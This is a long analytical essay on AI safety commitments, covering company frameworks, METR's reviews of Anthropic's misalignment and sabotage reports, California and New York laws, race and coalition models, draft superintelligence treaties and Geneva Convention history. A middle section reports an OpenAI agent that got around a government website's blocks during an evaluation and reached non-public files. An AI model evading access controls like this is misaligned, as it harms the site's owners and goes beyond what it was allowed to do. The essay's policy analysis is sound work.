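Other developers also make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

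In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework, and that Meta has weakened its own pause commitments.

OpenAI's conditions should make its clause on lowering safeguards harder to misuse than Google DeepMind's, because the public would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered a safeguard and could dispute its reasons. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety.

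All these clauses require a company to judge its rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Suppose two developers each have a model that could help design a pathogen, and each has promised strong filters unless the other's are weak. The first wrongly concludes that its rival's filters are poor and relaxes its own. The second now has a valid reason to do the same, and both end up with weaker filters even though neither wanted to go first. Better information could prevent this. A condition can also encourage a company to match a rival's stronger safeguards, so models of conditional cooperation do not always predict decline.

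### METR's access to private evidence

METR can check more than most auditors because some companies have shown it confidential material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic gives METR an unredacted copy, and METR publishes its opinion. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public text to change accordingly. METR expected similar changes after its May review of a section on automated research. Outside review can therefore improve what a company publishes, even if the reviewers can't control what it builds.

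In a review dated 20 October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

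That verdict is less reassuring because capabilities are improving quickly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A model could become much more dangerous before the next report, and METR doubts that Anthropic would notice.

The October review also shows that public evidence can mislead. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published material suggested. Anthropic ranks first in the Safety Index partly because it discloses so much. If private evidence makes the best-documented company look worse, the scores of companies that disclose less may be even less accurate, although nobody can say whether they are too high or too low.

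Outside reviewers still depend on companies for access. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has had to approve the choice of reviewer and has been able to request a review. But the policy requires a review only if a report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

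### The delay in telling Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The incident tested a different kind of promise, which was to tell others when something goes wrong. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The website, run by the agency Services Australia, publishes Medicare statistics. When it blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

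The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so the larger failure was in monitoring, though much of the criticism concerned the full 84 days. OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

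OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, which staff checked only once a day. The agency then took five more days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also described delays in Canberra. The Australian government was therefore partly responsible for the last few days of the delay, but it could not have acted in the first 84 days.

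On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six example cases. These did not include the Australian break-in, which OpenAI had known about for over a month. Under the framework, cases that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of them "as soon as possible". There are good reasons to delay publication while a website is still vulnerable, but not to delay telling its owner privately. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

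OpenAI did not clearly break a specific pledge. In 2023 it promised to share information about safety risks with governments and other companies, but that promise had no deadline and did not mention accident victims. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI was one of only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, because it had an agreement with a US agency. OpenAI could keep that agreement and still not inform Australia for months.

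### What California and New York now require

Two state laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

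New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and creates a state office to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws require companies to publish a framework, the most visible promise made in Seoul, and penalize those that don't. The laws probably influenced companies before anyone paid a fine. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That makes it harder to credit the voluntary pledge for what companies have done since Seoul.

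SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause, since Anthropic explained the change. The law requires a company to follow its current framework, however modest, and largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

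A company can also put its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not designed to cover everything the law requires. The separation may just be convenient, but it could also let a developer make ambitious promises in one document while facing penalties only for breaching the duties in the other.

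The reporting rules set tighter deadlines than any of the pledges. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. If the Australian break-in had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI's 30 days would have been too long under either law. It probably did not count in California, where the law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. The agent had evaded an Australian agency's security and, as far as is known, had hurt nobody. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to California officials, and SB 53 does not require them to warn a foreign government.

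## Models and laboratory experiments on partial coalitions

California can bind only developers in its jurisdiction, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, so most AI safety commitments will have holdouts. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a group can keep its promises when outsiders share the benefits without contributing. Their models suggest that a small group often can, but that it may achieve much less than everyone could together.

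### When a group with holdouts holds together

In a 1983 study of cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues defined a group as stable if no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. In 1994 Scott Barrett applied the same conditions to environmental treaties. No court can make a state join such a treaty, and people in a state that stays out still breathe the cleaner air.

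Suppose ten players can each show restraint, for instance by holding back a model until they have tested it. Restraint lowers a player's payoff by 3.5 but gives each of the ten, including that player, a benefit of 1. A player deciding alone would therefore lose 2.5 by showing restraint, so without an agreement nobody does and everyone gets zero. Now suppose some of the players form a group whose members decide jointly.

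1. *The smallest useful group has four members.* If three members restrain themselves, each gets 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they don't bother. With four, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.
2. *None of the four gains by leaving.* If one left, the other three would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5.
3. *None of the six outsiders gains by joining.* An outsider gets 4 at no cost. As a fifth member it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5.
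4. *Larger groups shrink.* A member of a group of five gets 1.5, but would get 4 by leaving, because the other four would carry on. Even with all ten inside, a member gets 6.5 and could get 9 by leaving.
5. *The group achieves less than half of what is possible.* The members get 4 × 0.5 = 2 in total and the outsiders 6 × 4 = 24, which makes 26. If all ten took part, the total would be 10 × 6.5 = 65.

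Groups of one or two also pass both tests, but only because they do nothing. A group of four is the only stable group that restrains anyone. Partial adherence can therefore last, even though each outsider gets eight times as much as each member and every player would prefer to be outside.

The group of four stays together because the other three would give up if one left. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause, arguing that restraint by too few developers hurts them a lot and achieves little.

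Barrett also found that treaties tend to attract many members when there is little to gain from cooperation. If restraint in the example cost 9.5, all ten players would have to take part, but their total gain would be only 5. If it cost 1.5, two members would be enough, and they would produce a total gain of 17 out of a possible 85. Wide membership can therefore be a sign that a treaty achieves little, just as high compliance may be a sign that its duties require little change in behavior.

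### Dangers that one holdout can cause alone

Incident reporting works roughly like the example. If five of ten developers report how their AI agents escaped from tests, all ten can learn from those mistakes. Developers that don't report leave a gap, but the other reports are still useful. The main problem is that a developer can read its rivals' reports and keep its own accidents secret.

Members could discourage this by sharing detailed reports only with each other. If outsiders in the example got nothing from a group of four, joining would raise an outsider's payoff from 0 to 1.5, and eventually all ten would join. But until then, the developers outside the group would miss the warnings, and they might be the ones that needed them most.

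A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is different. If such a system could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, a single builder would be enough to defeat the ban's purpose. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In a simple version with ten players, each gives up 3.5 by holding back and receives 10 if all ten do so, but nothing otherwise. When all ten hold back, each gains 6.5 overall, and nobody wants to leave because a player that left would lose the protection too. If only nine held back, each of them would lose 3.5.

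Universal restraint is therefore stable in this version. No restraint is also stable, because a player that expects someone else to break the ban has no reason to observe it. A single player that doubts the danger, or expects to gain more than 6.5 from building the system, can ruin the arrangement for everyone.

A partial ban could still delay dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but it would not remove the danger.

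### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses once how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The model includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a catastrophe.

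Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. The second team therefore has no reason to do this, but it would have one if the leader were any more careful. The leader stops at 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. If enmity were 1, the leader would stop at 0.3, and the chance would be 70%.

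More teams generally make the race more dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that knowing more about a rival's progress also tends to make it more dangerous, because it can encourage teams to skimp on safety. The second effect looks like a reason not to make developers disclose what they have built.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily. If the leading firm's capabilities exceed this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending largely on what each firm expects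 the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to their rivals. Information can tempt teams that choose once to undercut a rival, but it helps firms deter a sprint when they can respond to one. Real developers can change their plans within months, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model more realistic on this point and strengthens the case for disclosing AI models that companies use only internally. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so their firms may race even when a disaster would harm the public far more than it would harm them.

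Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study what pledges can add. In their model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but the winner may lose everything in an accident. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies succeed. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the model's formulas give three ranges of risk:

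- Below about 33%, the developers do better on average by working unsafely, and they do so.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads.
- Above 78%, safe work spreads without any help.

Punishing all unsafe work reduces it in the middle range but also suppresses profitable risk-taking in the lowest range. Han and colleagues instead let developers pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. The penalty applies only to a developer that breaks its pledge, and it slows that developer down. This arrangement reduces unsafe work in the middle range and leaves developers free to take risks in the lowest. When punishment is costly or weak, some developers pledge and then cheat.

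The White House Accord has no such penalty. California's SB 53 comes closer with its fines, but large developers cannot opt out of it. But the model is a poor guide to catastrophic risks. In the model, a one-in-three chance of disaster is acceptable because only the racers can lose, so it cannot be used to justify letting developers opt out of rules that protect everybody else.

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state wins by racing, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Setting the value of a safe win at 1, the model shows how costly a loss of control would have to be before a pause made sense. For equally capable states that see the race as winner-takes-all and have little doubt that they can build superintelligence, the formulas give these results:

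- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

These figures change when one state is ahead. If the leading state would have a 73% chance of winning when both raced, a cost of only 0.4 would be enough to keep it in a mutual pause. The weaker state would need a cost of about 2.8, so it is more likely to hold out.

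Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. That evidence is fairly weak, since a government can found an institute and still want to win the race. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model's "pause" is also unusual because the states continue with maximum safety and one eventually wins, so the results apply less to a permanent ban.

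*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for largely assuming winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist and companies can cooperate on safety tests. Relaxing this assumption in the model by Roussel and colleagues, by lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, halves the cost at which equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.

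### Why a verified pause may not last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a pause in which a leading country and a follower freeze their AI capabilities, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to detect in time. Monitoring needs to catch cheating in time in only about 32% of cases to remove the gain from it, because a country that cheats then expects 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no more than it gets by cooperating.

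But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power. After two years of the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, compared with 12 months at the start. Inspectors therefore have to find a secret project sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting.

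The pause is harder to sustain when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for monitoring at the original price. Verified safety research by both countries helps by making cooperation more valuable. In one version, it extends the pause from 18.9 months to 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model is more convincing on the general point that inspections good enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later, unless the parties also limit new chips. Monitoring at the minimum adequate level still lets 68% of secret advances succeed. It may deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but it offers little reassurance if one success could be catastrophic.

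Extreme danger can also weaken an agreement. A country's threat to restart its own programme if it discovers cheating deters others only if it would be willing to do so. In Gan's model, if a race had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the country would initially prefer to keep waiting. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4.

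### Experiments with danger thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate better when they know how much their group must contribute to avoid a loss. Groups of ten students could make non-binding pledges and then contribute chips to a common pool. If the group contributed too little, every member lost money. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. In some versions, the size of the loss was also uncertain.

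Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided the loss, even if they didn't know how large it would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and failure was almost certain. Players pledged less than they had proposed for the group, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

The incentives explain the difference. Suppose contributing another chip costs its owner €1. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, contributing that chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the whole group but only 15 cents to the chip's owner, so the owner keeps the chip even though the group would benefit from it.

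With these numbers, the chip is worth its price to its owner only if the range is no wider than 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call such a boundary a "dividing line". They predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below the line and fail when it was above, and their results strongly supported the prediction. A modest reduction in uncertainty may therefore have no effect unless it brings uncertainty below the line.

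A separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did especially badly when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. It helped when players signaled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

Governments trying to avoid dangerous AI are in the worse position, because nobody knows how much training would produce a catastrophic capability, or even how likely different amounts are to do so. A treaty can ban training above an exact amount of computing power, which makes violations easier to identify. But a government will not expect disaster from slightly exceeding a limit that negotiators chose. The experiments suggest that it may need another reason to comply, such as a penalty.

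Researchers have also begun to study AI races in the laboratory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development gives a company an advantage in that round but raises the risk of losing the final prize. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the players don't know when it will end.

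*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes another simplified race, in which falling behind led people to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk to 60% or 90% had no statistically clear effect. Players also tended to copy their rival's previous choice, which suggests that clauses letting a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does could spread carelessness. However, students or online volunteers with small sums at stake may behave differently from company boards. Frontier language models are not an easy substitute for human players, because they chose more extreme strategies than people did.

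### How draft AI treaties try to change the incentives

Several draft treaties try to make joining more attractive and cheating less attractive. The most detailed is the international agreement on superintelligence drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter text built around a limit on training. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with human extinction, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would pause development only when evaluators found the risks unacceptable.

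| | MIRI agreement | Global compute cap | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10^24 operations, monitored from 10^22 | Banned above 10^24 operations, regulated from 10^21 | Allowed above a set threshold, subject to audits |
| Who can order a stop | Authorities created by the coalition | National governments, until they create an agency | A network of AI safety institutes |
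| States needed | The US and China, then nearly all others | Any two states for entry into force | The US and China, to be effective |

The limit of 10^24 operations is strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. SB 53 begins to apply only at 10^26, a hundred times the limit.

#### Entry thresholds and chips

A treaty can protect early joiners by taking effect only when enough states have ratified it. If the treaty in the ten-player example required all ten to join, a player that refused would get nothing instead of 6.5. But the other nine could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without that player, so a holdout might reasonably expect them to drop the requirement.

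Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it. Two countries without frontier developers could bring it into force, and if the United States then joined without China, it would have to stop large training runs while China could continue. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify before the treaty took effect would protect each of them better.

Members can also penalize outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade measures. In the ten-player example, a player that joins a working group gives up 3.5 and adds 1 to its own benefit, for a net loss of 2.5. If members can impose a loss greater than 2.5 on each outsider, every outsider gains by joining, and nobody gains by leaving the full group.

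Withholding chips could provide that penalty, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a version of MIRI's approach that would normally forbid members to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them. The ban would work only if the main producers joined and smuggling stayed rare, and it would give a determined holdout a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Miotti's text has no equivalent ban on sales.

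The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft goes much further by allowing members, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy AI facilities, including those of non-members. The threat might deter a weak state, but it would be far less credible against a nuclear power, and carrying it out could start a war.

#### Verification and exit

Verification is meant to reassure members that nobody is cheating. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors could measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared work to check it against the operator's report. They could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Miotti's treaty requires states to report their large concentrations of chips, but leaves the inspection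 rules and the agency to later negotiations.

Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. MIRI's agreement cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a run of about 4 × 10^21 operations could match what takes 10^24 today, and it would be too small to need approval. MIRI would therefore restrict research on more efficient AI and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Miotti would instead review the limit every year, which avoids restricting research but requires states to keep agreeing on lower limits.

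A treaty also has to deal with a member that leaves to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs to argue that the most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. MIRI's requirement that a departing state give up its large chip clusters follows that logic, although a state that wanted to race might also break the requirement. Under Miotti's treaty, a departing state gives six months' notice and can keep its chips.

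#### Staged duties and conditional pauses

MIRI's agreement includes a plan to begin with transparency and confidence-building and add stricter duties as political support grows. Governments could test each other's reliability before risking much, but chips would spread and algorithms would improve during the delay. The annotations to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft advise against smaller steps that leave AI research running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

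The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets governments sign before they agree on how dangerous AI is. Auditors would examine models, information security and company governance, and the safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. A government that expects AI to remain safe can sign because it doubts that a pause will ever happen, while one that fears catastrophe gains a way to prevent it.

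The main difficulty is deciding what should trigger a pause. MIRI argues in its agreement that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and that governments must stop training before a dangerous model exists. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which supports this concern. A state whose leading company faced a pause would also have strong reason to dispute the evaluation result. A fixed limit, however, can ban safe models along with dangerous ones. A low limit that triggers audits, combined with a power to stop training early, might reduce both problems, but evaluators would still have to recognise danger in time.

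#### The objection that the leading powers won't join

All three proposals require countries with an advantage to give up some of it. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's post compared this with climate policy, where large economies have resisted costs they consider disproportionate, and noted that the United States had recently become less willing to bind itself. The commenter suggested that regional groups such as the EU and the African Union could take the lead. Those groups could influence their own markets but could not stop training in the United States or China.

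In its agreement, MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist, but argues that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be unacceptable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, fear can turn a race into a mutual pause. But two governments that both fear superintelligence may still race if each expects the other to, so they would also need trust or good verification.

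Another objection is that letting governments track chips and researchers would give them dangerous powers. In its agreement, MIRI answers that an uncontrolled race could concentrate far more power in the few people who controlled the first superintelligence, and it suggests narrow legal authority and multilateral checks. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under surveillance for years and get much less protection in return.

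## The Geneva Conventions, their protocols and the weapons treaties

For more than 75 years, many governments have accepted only some of the rules of war. These rules, called international humanitarian law, limit how armies fight and how they treat people who are not fighting or can no longer fight. A government at war can lose territory or fall from power, yet no state has ever left the core treaties. However, five European countries have recently left a treaty banning landmines.

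### Four conventions and three protocols

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, wounded or shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. A state can leave on a year's notice. If it gives notice while at war, it remains bound until the war is over and the people the Conventions protect have gone home.

Governments added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 and a third in 2005. The table's count of parties to the Conventions comes from Ultes (2026), *Support for "Global IHL Initiative"*. The protocol figures come from a June 2024 count by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024), which promotes these treaties. The ICRC noted with regret that no state had joined a protocol during its latest reporting period.

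| Treaty | Main subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | People in an army's power | 196 |
| Protocol I, 1977 | Wars between states, including how armies attack | 174 |
| Protocol II, 1977 | Civil wars | 169 |
| Protocol III, 2005 | A new protective emblem, the red crystal | 79 |

Protocol III has the fewest parties even though its obligations are the lightest. Most governments are content with the red cross or red crescent and have no pressing reason to ratify it. A protocol can therefore have few parties without being demanding.

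Protocol I demands the most, because the Conventions mainly protect people an army already holds, while Protocol I also restricts what the army may attack. For example, a commander who wants to bomb a fuel depot next to a block of flats must check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the danger to residents, and cancel the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Protocol I also forbids an army to attack civilians in reprisal for attacks on its own civilians.

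The 1949 Conventions contain only one article on civil wars, which requires humane treatment of people who are not fighting. Protocol II adds basic rights at trial, protection for medical staff, and bans on attacking civilians or deliberately starving them. But it applies only when rebels control enough territory to carry out sustained operations. A government that has joined Protocol II therefore has no obligations under it when fighting a smaller revolt.

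Parties to Protocol I can also declare that they accept investigations by an international fact-finding commission, but by the ICRC's count only 76 of the 174 parties had done so. Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019 but stayed in the Protocol. Governments have been much more willing to accept rules than investigations, which is discouraging for AI treaties that depend on inspection.

The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have joined neither Protocol I nor Protocol II. The next table shows seven military powers, all parties to the 1949 Conventions. It also covers the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs.

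| Government | Protocol I | Protocol II | Protocol III | Landmine ban | Cluster munition ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed only | Signed only | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Signed only | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | Yes, with reservations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
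| France | Yes, with reservations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the United States refused Protocol I

The United States helped negotiate the 1977 protocols and signed both. After years of review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the departments of State, Defense and Justice agreed to reject Protocol I and send Protocol II to the Senate, according to the U.S. Department of State memo *1977 Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (21 March 1986).

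President Reagan announced the decision in January 1987. In his message to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1987), he called Protocol I "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and made two main objections. Protocol I treats wars of national liberation as international conflicts, which Reagan thought made the law depend on the moral merits of a cause. It also lets some irregular fighters keep the status of soldiers when they do not distinguish themselves from civilians in the traditional way, which he argued would endanger the civilians they hide among. He also said that the Joint Chiefs found several other provisions militarily unacceptable, and that reservations could not fix the problems.

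The government's private papers broadly match these reasons. In 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained that the key provision favoured "terrorists and other irregulars at the expense of civilians", according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2023). The documents also suggest that the Pentagon's objections mattered more than Reagan's message implies, since the message gives the Joint Chiefs only one sentence. Similar papers on AI commitments could settle many of the arguments about why governments refused those commitments.

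George Aldrich, who had led the American delegation at the negotiations, argued in *Prospects for United States Ratification of Additional Protocol I* that Reagan's advisers had exaggerated the protocol's flaws and ignored statements of understanding that would have remedied them. Reagan had presented the refusal to ratify as a way to deny terrorist groups legitimacy, which made it harder to reverse. The ILA American Branch (2016), an association of international lawyers, says the political nature of the decision has influenced the debate ever since.

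Reagan strongly supported Protocol II and asked the Senate to approve it promptly, but the Senate still has not done so. In March 2011, Clinton and Gates (2011), the secretaries of state and defence, told senators that every administration since Reagan's had supported ratification, and that a new review had found the Protocol consistent with American military practice. The United States is outside Protocol I because a president rejected it and outside Protocol II because the Senate never acted, a difference that a list of parties does not show.

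Reagan had also planned to adopt the "positive provisions" of Protocol I as customary law. In 2011 the Obama administration did this for Article 75, which sets minimum standards for the treatment and trial of detainees. The White House said it would apply these standards "out of a sense of legal obligation" and expected all other nations to do the same. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that this wording in effect accepted Article 75 as customary law. The administration still had serious concerns about the rest of Protocol I, according to Lawfare's *Obama's Announcements on International Law*.

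The promise covered only people detained in international conflicts, and the United States regarded its war with al-Qaeda as non-international. Choosing rules one at a time also lets a government decide how much it is obliged to do. A treaty reservation is at least listed publicly, and other parties can object to it.

### How Britain and France joined with reservations

Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998 and France joined in 2001, both with long lists of reservations and interpretative declarations. Several addressed Reagan's complaints. Britain said, for example, that it would not be bound by a liberation movement's declaration under the Protocol unless it had recognised the movement as a genuine representative of its people. Both governments limited the relaxed rule on irregular fighters to occupied territory and wars of national liberation, and said that the Protocol does not regulate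 nuclear weapons.

This is fairly good evidence that Reagan was wrong about reservations, at least legally. But Britain and France had an easier decision. By 1998 most colonial wars had ended and apartheid had fallen, so the clause on national liberation mattered much less than in 1987. Reservations also could not have resolved Reagan's political objection to endorsing the text at all.

Britain accepted the ban on reprisals only conditionally. If an enemy deliberately commits serious attacks on civilians, Britain claims a right to respond with measures that Protocol I would otherwise forbid. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning and the British government has decided at its highest level to respond. France reserved a vaguer right to use means it considers indispensable to protect its civilians from such attacks.

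OpenAI's framework also lets it relax a safeguard because of what a rival does, but OpenAI would do so to adjust to the rival's conduct, whereas Britain would break the rule to make its enemy obey it again. Britain must also warn its enemy first, while OpenAI need not warn the rival or give it time to improve. An AI company that wanted its condition to discourage carelessness could require a warning first, as Britain does.

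### How customary law reaches states outside the protocols

A state that declines a protocol may still owe some of the same duties under customary law. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it and believe that the law requires them to. An army that feeds its prisoners only to prevent riots, for example, is not acting on that belief.

In 1995 an international conference asked the ICRC to report on the customary rules of war. MacLaren and Schwendimann's *An Exercise in the Development of International Law* says the ICRC presented its study in March 2005. According to Crimes of War, the study identified 161 rules and concluded that 149 of them apply in civil wars, which treaties cover much less extensively. Many of the rules resemble provisions of the protocols. If the study is right, customary law binds the United States, India and Israel to much of what they declined to ratify.

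The American government disputed the ICRC's method. In *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Bellinger and Haynes (2007) agreed that a significant number of the rules bind everyone in wars between states. But they thought the ICRC had relied too much on military manuals and non-binding UN resolutions, and too little on what armies do in combat. They also wanted states with a long experience of war, which include the United States, to count for more.

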